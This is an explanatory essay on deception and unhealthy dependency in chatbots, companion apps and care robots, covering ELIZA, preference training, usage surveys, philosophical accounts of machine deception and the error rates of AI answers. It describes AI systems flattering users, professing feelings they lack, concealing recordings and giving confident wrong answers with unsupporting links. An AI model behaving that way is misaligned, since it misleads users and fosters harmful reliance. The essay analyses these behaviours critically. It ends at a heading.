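# Deception and unhealthy dependency in conversational and assistive technology

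## Machines that answer, assist and keep company

Conversational systems, such as chatbots and voice assistants, are programs that answer people in ordinary written or spoken language. Assistive technology is a broader category of devices and software that help people do what they find hard or cannot do alone, from reading aids to robots that help care for older people. Parents, clinicians and legislators attribute two harms to such technology. One is deception, in which a system causes or sustains a false belief in its user, though scholars disagree about whether deception also requires an intention to deceive. The other is unhealthy dependency, a reliance that harms users more than it helps them and that they find hard to reduce.

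An ordinary case shows where deception and dependency could each begin. A woman quarrels with her sister over who should look after their father. That night she types her side into a chatbot and asks whether she was wrong. It replies, warmly and fluently, that she was right and that anyone in her position would feel hurt. She sleeps better, and the next evening she comes back with a text message from her sister. By the end of the month she is opening the chatbot every night.

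She may now hold two false beliefs. The first is that the program's verdict is independent evidence of what her sister said or meant. The program had only her account of the quarrel, and her sister might have got the same comfort by typing in her own version. The second is that the reply is the opinion of something that weighed both sides, or that has come to know her and cares how she is. She can believe all of this without the reply stating any of it.

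A woman who talks to a chatbot about a family quarrel for half an hour in the evenings may be becoming dependent on it. The chatbot could be replacing the phone call that would end the quarrel, which gets harder to make the longer she leaves it. Or it could work as a diary does and leave her calm enough to call. The number of visits does not show which is happening. It matters more whether she still talks to anyone else about her family, and how she copes on a night when the service is down. Deception and dependency can also occur separately. She could know that the software flatters her, believe nothing false, and still be unable to sleep without it. Or she could trust one bad answer, send her sister an angry message, and never open the program again.

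### The kinds of system

The woman used a general chatbot. Programs of this kind, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, respond to requests about essays, computer code and family quarrels alike. A companion chatbot is one that its maker designs or markets as a friend, partner or confidant. Replika and Character.AI are well-known examples, and their users typically talk to a character with a name, a face and a personality.

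Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa take spoken requests and answer aloud, often through a smart speaker in the kitchen or bedroom. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about a third have a smart speaker. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they had. These summaries give users a single composed answer before they reach the links, where they could see that sources disagree.

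Care robots also have a physical body. Some hold simple conversations with older people who live alone. Others, such as Paro, a furry robotic seal for people with dementia, respond to touch and voice with movements and animal sounds. Gottfried's team asked about speakers, doorbells, thermostats and vacuum cleaners in the home, so their survey did not count care robots.

These categories describe how companies sell the products better than how people use them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, concludes that lawmakers gain nothing useful by separating "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use for company, because the risks come from the technology they share and from design features that either can have. The woman with the sister is an example. Still, the study lists human-like design among the features associated with emotional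 harm, and a company selling a companion has more reason to include it.

### ELIZA

People credited a program with understanding long before programs could do much with language. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1967 and described it in a 1966 article. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who often reflects patients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose that setting because such a therapist can keep a conversation going without any knowledge of the world.

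The program worked by rules. It scanned the typed sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. It swapped "you" and "I", split the sentence around the keyword, and inserted one piece into a template. For example, it kept "very helpful" from "You are very helpful" and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful?" When it found no keyword, it printed a filler such as "Please go on" or brought back something the user had typed earlier.

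Users still confided in ELIZA. Weizenbaum's secretary reportedly asked him to leave the room so she could have a real conversation with the program. He was surprised, and wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He thought users unconsciously took the program's questions as signs of interest in them, even when they knew it had no feelings. The tendency to read too much understanding into a program's output is now called the ELIZA effect.

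Weizenbaum's evidence was a handful of anecdotes, and others have read such behaviour differently. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that many users avoided questions that would trip ELIZA up; she thought they wanted to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, who studies computational media, argues that the illusion breaks easily and that users in long sessions end up playing along, as readers do with a novel. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam thought his secretary had needed someone to talk to, and that he had mistaken this need for stupidity. On all three readings, people treated ELIZA as a listener even though they knew it was a program.

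Some of Weizenbaum's contemporaries drew a hopeful conclusion. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined a network of computer psychotherapy terminals. Weizenbaum called the idea obscene and became a lifelong critic of putting computers in such roles. The AI pioneer John McCarthy called his stance "moralistic and incoherent".

### How a present-day chatbot works

A present-day chatbot uses a large language model instead of ELIZA's hand-written frames. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, used to calculate a probability for every word or piece of a word that could come next in a text. Developers set the weights by training the model on enormous quantities of text from books and websites. The model predicts each next word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next word more probable.

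The software writes a reply by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating until the reply is complete. It produces both true sentences and plausible false ones this way. The choice of word is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. JCOTS notes that even the developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer.

A model with only this training continues text, and it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore adjust it further, and one of the methods is preference training. In a common version, people see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From a large number of such choices the developer fits a second model that gives each reply a score, *r*, such that the probability of a person preferring reply A to reply B is

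$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer A. A one-point lead for A means a 73% chance, and a three-point lead means 95%. The developer then adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

The score measures what raters liked, which is often close to what is good for the user but sometimes quite different. Suppose raters usually prefer a reply that takes the user's side in a disagreement with a sister to one that asks what the sister would say. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to take the user's side, even if nobody at the company wanted that. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery beyond what the facts warrant. Preference training is one of several influences, and developers can counteract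 the tendency, for instance by instructing raters to mark flattery down.

The company running the service can also put standing instructions before the conversation, where the user does not normally see them. A few paragraphs of instructions can make the same model act as a homework helper or an affectionate "partner".

Memory comes from the software around the model. Within one conversation, the system feeds the earlier messages back in with each new one, up to a length limit. Many services also carry material between conversations by saving short notes about the user or searching her old chats, then adding what seems relevant to the text the model receives. So on the tenth night the woman does not have to explain who her sister is. This is convenient and makes the program seem more like an acquaintance, but her unchecked side of the quarrel can also enter each new conversation as background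 fact.

### How many people use them

Most of the recent surveys are American. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. Use falls with age, from 66% of those under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over. Overall use has risen substantially since 2024, though the researchers changed the question's wording in between.

Far fewer adults in the same survey, 10%, reported using chatbots for emotional support, which is about one chatbot user in five. Among all adults under 30, whether or not they used chatbots, the share was one in five. According to The Next Web's (2026) account of the survey, 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship.

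Other surveys give much higher figures. In Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. The Korean journalist 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), describes the questions as covering personal, emotional or social matters, and this broader scope probably explains much of the gap with Pew's 10%. The woman asking about her sister would count under Elon's wording, but she would count under Pew's only if she thought of what she was getting as emotional support or advice. JCOTS also cites a figure of around a third of respondents over the previous year, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body.

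Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Pew in the autumn of 2025. They found that 64% use chatbots, and about three in ten of all those surveyed use them daily; 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, surveyed 1,204 children for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and found that 58% of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot by March 2026. These children are below the minimum age of 13 that most popular chatbots set, according to KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

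The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran similar surveys a year apart and found that the share of Americans aged 12 to 21 who had sought help from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed rose from 13.1% to 19.2%, according to The Washington Times (2026). Most of those who sought this help had told nobody. Among 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, 34% had used a chatbot for mental health support at least once and 27% in the past month, according to HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026).

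Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a much larger figure, but it cannot serve as a count of people on Replika or Character.AI. BusinessGhana's *Hopefully not Grok’s companions …* explains that the survey's definition of a companion could include ChatGPT or Claude when a teenager uses them for personal conversation.

Many young people ask AI for advice about other people, as in the opening example. The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* covers more than 5,500 students, nearly a third of whom use AI for advice on relationships or solving problems. All attend schools in the mental health charity's own programmes, so the sample is not nationally representative. 김 reports that the South Korean recruitment service Jinhaksa Catch polled 1,110 young job-seekers. Of these, 70% had confided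 a worry to an AI system, and 76% of that group had acted on its advice. Asked where they turn first with a worry, 31% named friends, 26% AI and 18% family.

Sometimes the user wants only reassurance. A 15-year-old in Texas quoted by KJZZ was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, even though it could not tell him his grade.

Two questions in Common Sense Media's 2026 survey bear closely on deception and dependency. Only 35% of the children knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Among those who use AI, 20% expected a month without it to be very or somewhat hard, as did 42% of daily users. The second result is weak evidence of dependency on chatbots, because the children were only predicting how hard it would be, and "AI" in the survey also covered search summaries, image generators and writing tools.

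## What counts as deception by a machine

A woman who asks a chatbot about her sister may come to believe that the chatbot cares how she is, although nobody at the company that runs it has told her so. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone has deceived her. Some hold that deception requires an intention to deceive, and others that her false belief is enough. They would agree that the company had deceived her if it convinced her that a trained counsellor was typing the replies, because it would have known this was false and intended her to believe it.

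### Intention or effect

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If nobody is fooled, there has only been an attempt to deceive. A person can deceive without saying anything, as when an unmarried man wears a wedding ring, or by making a true remark that leaves a false impression. A robot's face or a chatbot's tone could therefore deceive, as could its words.

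Philosophers include intention in the definition of deception because the dictionary sense, to cause someone to believe what is false, is too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive. So would a woman who tells a friend about a talk on "Lewis", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, if the friend thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Those who require intention say that she misled her friend without deceiving him.

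The philosopher Thomas Carson amends the definition so that a deceiver need not think the claim is false, but must not think it is true. If Michael does not know whether a bridge is safe and convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her. A language model that generates the sentence "the bridge is safe" may be in a similar position. But Michael intended to convince Gertrude, and it is unclear whether a language model intends anything.

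Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus instead on the person who ends up with the false belief. They argue that if someone believes a robot has emotions and cares about her, she has been deceived, even if its makers only meant to entertain. They point to the viceroy butterfly, which has no intention to deceive but keeps birds away because its markings resemble those of the inedible monarch. They also point to the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia. Toy companies designed the dolls for children, yet some residents take them for real babies, try to feed them and give up their own beds for them.

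The butterfly is a better example of deception than the doll. Viceroys have those markings because birds that made the mistake left their ancestors alone, so the false signal persists because of the mistake it causes. Nobody designed the doll for its effect on people with dementia. If the doll deceives, it is hard to see why the white object in red light does not, and "deception" would then cover every mistake anyone makes about an object.

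Preference training makes chatbots more like the butterfly. If raters prefer replies that sound as though someone cares, training makes such replies more common because of their effect on people, whether or not anyone at the company wanted users to believe that the chatbot cares. The comparison is imperfect because a rater can enjoy a warm reply without believing anything false. Still, it gives a reason to say that a machine can deceive without intention, and that reason does not apply to every misunderstanding.

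Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who have written on the ethics of care robots, define deception much more narrowly. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, Sorell and Draper consider a robot's design deceptive only if its designers intentionally mislead people into thinking the robot is a real human or animal. This rarely happens with robots, except perhaps briefly. It is easier to imagine with a chatbot, since people typing to it see no face or body that would show it is a machine. Sorell and Draper also think deception in robotics is wrong only when the deceiver wants to manipulate someone for his own ends. Sharkey and Sharkey would judge it by the likely harm to individuals and society, whatever the motives.

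Part of this dispute is about what "deception" means, and both sides could agree on every fact about the woman and her chatbot. The definition matters in practice because it affects what a company with innocent motives has to answer for. Researchers can find out what users believe and what happens to them as a result, but they can rarely see why a company made a design choice. That is a good reason to use the effect on users to decide whether there has been deception, and to consider intention when judging how much to blame someone for it.

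### Whose intention could count

Sharkey and Sharkey dismiss holding the machine itself responsible. The roboticist Ronald Arkin described his robots as having deceived an observer about their route, but a programmer had written that behaviour by hand. In another experiment, robots evolved the capacity to send misleading signals to other robots, but people had set up the conditions and the goal. These examples show who should answer for a robot's behaviour, but not that a trained system could never have a goal that nobody gave it. Danaher allows for this possibility in *Robot Betrayal*. He writes that even a simple algorithm has an output that it "aims" at in a thin sense, and that a sophisticated robot might learn to mislead people as a step towards another goal.

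The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that even when designers intend only to amuse, deception can be "foreseen but not intended". A machine that produces the words "I love you" has no corresponding mental state, and its designer can predict how some users will take them. Sharkey and Sharkey apply this to robot pets, and their charge is closer to negligence than to lying. The makers may want to entertain and educate a child, but they should have foreseen that the child might think the pet was alive.

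Sellers sometimes make the false claim outright. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, quotes promotional material that called Sony's robot dog AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". AIBO had a plastic body and a mechanical gait, and Sparrow suspects that most of its roughly 90,000 buyers thought they were getting a clever toy. He also doubts that its design team saw it as a friend for life. So the marketing department could have attempted a deception without the engineers taking part. Work on a chatbot may even be split between companies, with one training the model and another writing its standing instructions.

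Danaher suggests that anyone assessing a robot should ask whose motives its signals serve. He calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Edmond Rostand's play, in which Cyrano writes love letters for Christian and Roxane falls in love believing that Christian wrote them.

### Danaher's three kinds

On Danaher's account, a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates what people normally expect of such signals and this serves some further end, either the robot's own or a third party's. The signal usually violates expectations because it is false or misleading. Danaher divides deceptive signals by what they are about.

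*External state deception* concerns the world outside the robot. Danaher's example is a diagnostic robot that misleads a patient about her health to tempt her into treatment she does not need. *Superficial state deception* suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state it lacks, as when a robot turns its eyes towards someone but cannot see. *Hidden state deception* conceals a capacity the robot has. For example, a robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a camera elsewhere in its body keeps recording.

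Danaher writes about physical robots, but the same distinctions apply to chatbots. A chatbot that writes "I missed you" signals a feeling it presumably lacks. One that acts like a confidant while collecting information for advertisers conceals something it does.

He thinks a robot's false statements about the world raise no new philosophical issue, since the rules that apply to a doctor who misleads a patient should also apply to a robot. He thinks most superficial state deception is not deception at all, for reasons given below. Concealment troubles him most, and he compares it to betrayal.

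The comparison rests on the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship and family. Thick relations involve a shared history and sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Someone betrays such a relation by giving the other person good reason to re-evaluate what it meant. Companies market some robots as friends or carers, and Danaher argues that a robot can build up a thick relation with someone by sharing her daily life, reacting to her and laughing with her. If it has been sending recordings to its maker all along, she loses her privacy and also has to reconsider what the relation meant. Danaher concludes that an appeal to the greater good should not easily excuse this, and that the robot owes its loyalty to the user, not the manufacturer.

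Danaher considers two possible objections. Margalit suggests at one point that only humans can have thick relations. Experiments have also found that people give outcomes more weight when judging robots than when judging humans, which might mean that they do not expect loyalty from a robot. Danaher replies that those experiments used trolley dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and did not involve companion robots. In any case, what people expect from robots does not determine what they ought to expect.

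A more serious difficulty is that concealment can betray a friendship only if there was one. Danaher accepts this and notes the irony that, to condemn the hidden camera as a betrayal, he has to defend the robot's displays of affection as genuine. But he may not need to defend them. A swindler who befriends a widow to get at her bank statements wrongs her more deeply than a burglar would because she trusted him, even though the friendship was false. So critics who think all robot affection is fake can also treat concealment as especially wrong.

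Concealment is also not always the most harmful of the three. Unnecessary surgery on a diagnostic robot's advice could do far more damage than a secret recording of someone's kitchen. Danaher has identified a distinctive wrong, but how much harm it does varies from case to case.

### The argument about machines that seem to care

Much of the criticism of companion robots depends on whether their displays of affection deceive people. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006) argue in *In the hands of machines?* that these displays are deceptive when they make people feel cared for. Their argument, with the woman and her chatbot in place of an older person and a robot, is roughly as follows.

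1. The machine behaves in ways that express care when a person does the same. It asks how she slept and writes that it is sorry about her sister.
2. This leads her to believe, perhaps without noticing, that the machine cares about her.
3. The machine does not care about her or about anyone.
4. Her belief is therefore false, and the machine's behaviour caused it.
5. To cause a false belief in someone is to deceive her.
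6. The machine therefore deceives her.

Someone who thinks deception requires intention will deny that causing a false belief is enough to count as deceiving. Sparrow and Sparrow can largely avoid that dispute because they criticize the people who want to put robots in caring roles. Those people know what the robots are, and Sparrow and Sparrow argue that the plan works only if users don't know this.

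Danaher rejects the confident claim that the machine does not care. His position, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that for ethical purposes outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states. He knows that he loves his partner because he feels it, but she can only go by what he does. He argues that neither biology nor the presence of a normal brain should override this evidence. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue but behave like everyone else, and nobody calls their feelings fake. If a robot behaved completely and consistently like a friend, people would be warranted in treating it as one. His thesis concerns what people have reason to believe, and he does not claim that such behaviour is itself friendship.

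This argument is weaker for present-day chatbots than for the robots Danaher imagines. People know things about a chatbot's history that they do not know about a stranger's. It learned from human writing to produce what a caring person might write, and its affection may come from the company's standing instructions. Knowing this weakens its behaviour as evidence of feeling, just as learning that someone is following a script weakens their tears as evidence of grief. Danaher's own standard of completeness and consistency is also hard to meet, because a user sees only the behaviour that one set of instructions produces, and the same model might be curt with her under different instructions.

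A chatbot's declaration of love can be deceptive even if nobody has proved that chatbots lack feelings. If there is no good evidence that a chatbot cares, one that professes love without qualification makes its user more confident that it cares than the evidence justifies. She then has a false belief about how strong her reasons are.

The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that a user can react emotionally to a machine without believing that it has a mind. On their view, human-like cues work much as a smile does, triggering an immediate emotional reaction that helps two parties coordinate. This reaction comes before the user interprets the cues.

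### A user who knows it is software

The woman might still feel cared for even if she would correctly say, if asked, what she was talking to. Sparrow and Sparrow would say that she may be unconsciously deluded. Damiano and Dumouchel would say that she is responding to a cue, as people cry at a film without believing that the character exists.

*Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) collects experiments on how strong such responses can be. One robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first divulging "secrets" of its own. People helped another robot for nearly 30% longer when it followed a script that fitted their cultural background. In other experiments, robots led people to pour orange juice over a plant and to take a wrong turn in an evacuation. Berzuk's team concludes that even a well-informed person may be unable to resist, because these social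 instincts appear very early and people attribute feelings even to moving geometric shapes.

These experiments show that machines can influence people, but they are poor evidence that people hold false beliefs about machines. A participant who pours juice over a plant in a laboratory may think the researchers want this. A better test of whether the woman believes her chatbot cares would be to look for behavior that makes sense only if she does. For example, she might log in because she thinks it would be lonely without her, or trust it to keep a secret from the company that runs it. If she does neither, and just finds it soothing to put the quarrel into words, she may have no false belief about the chatbot.

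Sparrow and Sparrow hold that people can benefit from feeling cared for by a robot only if they are deluded. They compare the pleasure an undeluded person might take in a robot to having an interesting view from the window. But a diary can calm someone who knows it doesn't care about them, and a chatbot might do the same. Experiments are needed to find out how much of a chatbot's comfort depends on a false belief, and the answer is likely to differ between users.

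Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares such technology to stage magic. Designers and users create the illusion together, and a user can enjoy it while knowing there is a trick. The media scholar Simone Natale uses a related term, banal deception, for the ordinary illusions that people accept as part of using a device, such as a voice assistant's name and friendly tone. He and Steven Umbrello place deception on a continuum from banal to strong. The idea of banal deception fits Weizenbaum's users, who confided in ELIZA even though they knew it was a program.

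Someone who accepts a machine's friendly voice has not thereby agreed to let the company use that friendliness to sell her things or collect her secrets, particularly if she does not know that the company is doing so.

### A person with dementia and a robot seal

Someone with dementia may no longer be able to play along with a robot while knowing it is a machine. Care homes use Paro, a robotic seal, to comfort residents, and some residents may take it for a live animal. Sparrow and Sparrow wrote about older people and robot carers in general, but their objection to deception seems to apply especially to people with dementia.

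Sparrow and Sparrow give two reasons for thinking a comforting delusion is bad. The first is that people have a duty to see the world as it is, and failing to do so is a minor moral fault. The second, more important reason is that people want to be loved and cared for, and merely believing that they are does not give them what they want. Sparrow and Sparrow borrow the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that would give its occupant a convincing illusion of a better life. Most people would refuse to exchange their real lives for it. On this view, a robot that comforts someone through a delusion harms her, and whoever provided it has treated her as an object to manipulate, even if they meant to make her happy.

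Sorell and Draper reply that Paro deceives nobody, because it can give comfort without anyone intending to make people believe it is a real seal. This is right about the manufacturer's aims, as Sharkey and Sharkey concede, but it doesn't help a resident who believes the seal is real anyway. Another reply is that human carers already deceive. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) describes how carers sometimes use mild deception when a resident's delusions conflict with her need for washing or safety, to spare her distress and loss of dignity. A robot that fully imitated a good carer would therefore sometimes deceive too. Some evidence also suggests that robot pets improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people, which Sharkey and Sharkey count in the robots' favour.

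Of the two reasons that Sparrow and Sparrow give, the appeal to duty is the weaker in cases of dementia, because a person who can no longer tell a robot from an animal has hardly failed in a duty. The appeal to what people want is harder to dismiss. A woman in the late stages of the disease may have no wish now for the seal to be real, but she may have had firm views ten years earlier about how she wanted to be treated. Whether those views should outweigh the comfort she now takes in the seal is a question that arises throughout dementia care, and it is no easier to answer for robots.

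False beliefs about robot pets can also cause distress. AusDoc's *‘Are we deliberately deceiving patients?’* quotes the researcher Wei Qi Koh, who knows of cases in which people thought a robot pet had died when its battery ran out. Quartz's *Robots will probably help care for you when you’re old* reports that health-care providers who use Paro say they introduce it factually. Providers who do this are not lying, but a resident may forget the explanation before the next visit.

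The most worrying false belief may be one held by relatives and staff. Sharkey and Sharkey warn that they could come to think a robot was meeting an older person's need for company, and so spend less time with her. Sparrow and Sparrow expect care homes to use robots to replace staff whatever the designers intend, since staffing made up 75–80% of operating costs in Australian high-care facilities when they wrote. The objection that robots could reduce human contact would stand even if every resident knew exactly what the seal was. It also suggests asking older people whether they would prefer a robot to a human carer, not just to no carer at all. Sparrow and Sparrow propose putting this question to a representative group, after giving them time to hear from roboticists and critics.

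### A child

A talking toy makes it harder for a child to keep track of what is pretence because it supplies its own voice, whereas a child talking to a teddy bear usually supplies both. Berzuk's team cites evidence that children treat robots as social beings and even friends, and tell them secrets that they would not tell an adult. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which toddlers bonded with a robot in their day-care centre over five months. They add that an internet-connected doll can pass on what a child confides, so a child who thinks of it as a friend may be wrong about its feelings and about who is listening. In Danaher's terms, she would then face both superficial state deception and hidden state deception.

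The feared long-term effects are much less certain. Sharkey and Sharkey worry that children could come to prefer a companion that always agrees and never needs anything, and that babies left in the prolonged care of robots might fail to form secure attachments to people. Their evidence about babies comes from studies of Romanian orphanages and from Harry Harlow's experiments, in which infant monkeys were given only wire or cloth "mothers". The orphans and monkeys had almost no loving contact with anyone, so their situation was very different from that of a baby who spends an hour a day with a robot. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that the risks are speculative, because no ethics committee would approve an experiment to test them.

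Parents deliberately sustain some false beliefs in their children. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, who hold that deception can be unintentional, also hold that it can occur by omission. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is leaving a child's belief in Santa Claus uncorrected. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) describes a "Santa Claus AI" problem for educational toys, which is when and how to tell the child that the system is not a person. Parents decide when to tell a child about Santa Claus, but a company that profits from the child's attachment to a toy has a reason to delay telling the child.

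### Levels of anthropomorphic deception

Babel and colleagues propose sorting systems by how human they present themselves as being. The first level is a human-like appearance or manner. The second adds agency, which means acting independently towards goals, and the third adds selfhood, which means having feelings, desires and a lasting identity.

| Level | How the system presents itself | Example | When Babel and colleagues might allow it |
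|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As a machine | Robot vacuum, drone | Where the task needs no human-like traits |
| 1 | Human-like, but open about being a machine | Assistant for finding information | Most applications |
| 2 | Human-like and apparently pursuing goals, with no reminder that it is a machine | Exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | With a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
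| 3 | As having feelings, desires and a lasting self | Suicide intervention that includes "I will miss you if you die" | Rarely, in life-or-death situations |

The proposal is a preliminary draft, and its definitions do not quite fit together. Babel and colleagues define deception as a deliberate act, then include human-like design that deceives people unintentionally. They say they take no position on whether AI could be sentient, but also call artificial selfhood a lie at present. The framework works better if one reads the levels as grades of unsupported claim, which requires no view about anyone's intentions or machine consciousness.

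On that reading, a chatbot that uses "I" and alludes to its own intentions without reminding users that it is a machine is already at Level 2 and would need a strong justification. A companion chatbot that professes love is at Level 3, which the proposal reserves for emergencies, although companies sell such companions as everyday entertainment. Babel and colleagues admit, however, that research casts doubt on whether a robot that keeps disclaiming agency can be an effective tutor or companion.

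The levels fit a robot with a fixed script more easily than a chatbot. A general chatbot may remind the woman on Monday that it is only a program, then say on Thursday that it has missed her when she asks if it has. A designer could not assign it a permanent level and would have to check what it says over many conversations, including those in which the user wants to hear that it cares.

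## Wrong answers given confidently, and answers that flatter

### One answer in place of many

A search for "how often do adults need vaccines" used to return a page of links, and a reader could compare answers from a health agency, a pharmacy chain and a newspaper. An answer engine, a search tool that writes its own reply from several sources, puts a single paragraph first. If that paragraph is wrong, the reader may see nothing that contradicts it.

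The computer scientists Martin Potthast, Matthias Hagen and Benno Stein describe the trade-off of direct answers in *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021). A direct answer settles a question, even a complicated one, in a single reply. This is quick, and users seem to prefer it, but it exposes them to errors. Potthast also writes in the seminar report *Conversational Search* (2020) that it leaves them with fewer possibilities to consider before they decide. Search engines have shown direct answers for years, as boxed facts and extracts above the links. Voice assistants narrow the choice further, because they usually read out one answer without indicating that others exist.

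In the eye-tracking study *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (2020), Wu, Sanderson and colleagues found that people concentrated more on the top results when a page included direct answers. Conversation may add to the effect. The linguist Emily Bender told MIT Technology Review (2022) that people who converse with a machine assume it understands them and interpret its replies accordingly. Her colleague Chirag Shah, who studies search, said that users already trust search results uncritically and that natural language makes this worse.

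A list of links gives a careful reader something to compare, but it does not guarantee good judgement either. Epstein, Lee and colleagues, in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, cite earlier experiments in which biased rankings shifted opinions and voting preferences by up to 80% in some demographic groups.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions on topics such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. Some participants saw an answer presented as AI-generated, and others saw identical text presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less when they thought AI had written it. Adding reference links raised their trust, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. Highlighting text in colour to show the model's confidence lowered trust, even where that confidence was high.

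The participants were wary, but they trusted answers more when they saw links, whether or not the links worked. Li and Aral measured trust by asking people to rate the answers, which is only a rough guide to how people would act on them. They also report that people who trusted AI answers more spent less time evaluating them.

### How often the answers are wrong

In a test for The New York Times, the AI company Oumi checked the accuracy of AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google moved them to a newer model.

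As the answers improved, the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. This implies that the share of all answers that were both correct and supported by their links fell from about 54% to 40%.

The Times, as quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. A 9% error rate would mean about 50 million an hour if every search produced a summary, but when Li and Aral ran thousands of real queries through Google, only 42% of those in the United States did. Everyday searches may also be easier or harder than the test questions. Google says the study has "serious holes", and The Decoder notes that Oumi did not examine whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

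Chatbots have done worse on the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters graded more than 3,000 replies from assistants including ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, they found a significant problem in 45% of the replies. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31%, and 20% had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of poor sourcing.

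The 20% figure is the closer comparison with Oumi's 9%, because a reply can have a significant problem without stating anything false. The graders also work for organisations whose reporting the assistants summarise, and the EBU was pressing regulators to enforce the law on information integrity. But the EBU and BBC also found that, in the BBC's part of the test, the share of replies with significant problems had fallen from 51% to 37% since an earlier round.

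Users often cannot tell which answers to doubt. A third of Americans who get news from chatbots said they generally find it difficult to determine what is true there, and 24% said it is easy, according to a survey described in Pew Research Center's *Study: AI assistants often misrepresent news content*.

### Mistake, indifference or deception

Suppose an answer engine states plainly that a museum is open on Mondays when it is closed. Most people would call this a mistake, since nobody, including the developers, wanted the answer to be wrong. But "mistake" usually implies that someone was trying to get it right, and a language model generates true and false sentences the same way, by picking probable words.

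Some philosophers therefore prefer Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit", meaning talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. The term fits a model that has learned only to continue text. It fits an answer engine less well, because developers also train and equip these systems to be accurate. The rise from 85% to 91% would be hard to explain if nothing in the system responded to whether an answer was true.

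The false opening hours and the assured tone need separate treatment. A viceroy butterfly's markings persist because they fool birds, but fooling visitors is not what makes wrong opening hours persist, and developers work to remove such errors. If the people who rate replies prefer assured ones, right or wrong, however, training will make an assured tone more common because of its effect on readers. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out that a person's expressed certainty helps listeners decide how far to revise their own beliefs. A chatbot often sounds fluent and confident regardless of its accuracy, so a reader who treats its tone as she would a person's may form a false belief about how reliable the answer is, even when the answer is correct.

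A link that does not support the sentence beside it is more plausibly deceptive, because readers assume the claim can be checked and trust it more. Whether the company is to blame depends partly on what it knows and does about the problem. Google discloses that its summaries are fallible by printing "AI responses may include mistakes" under them. But the same notice appears under every summary, so it does not help readers identify the wrong ones.

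### How preference training can reward agreement

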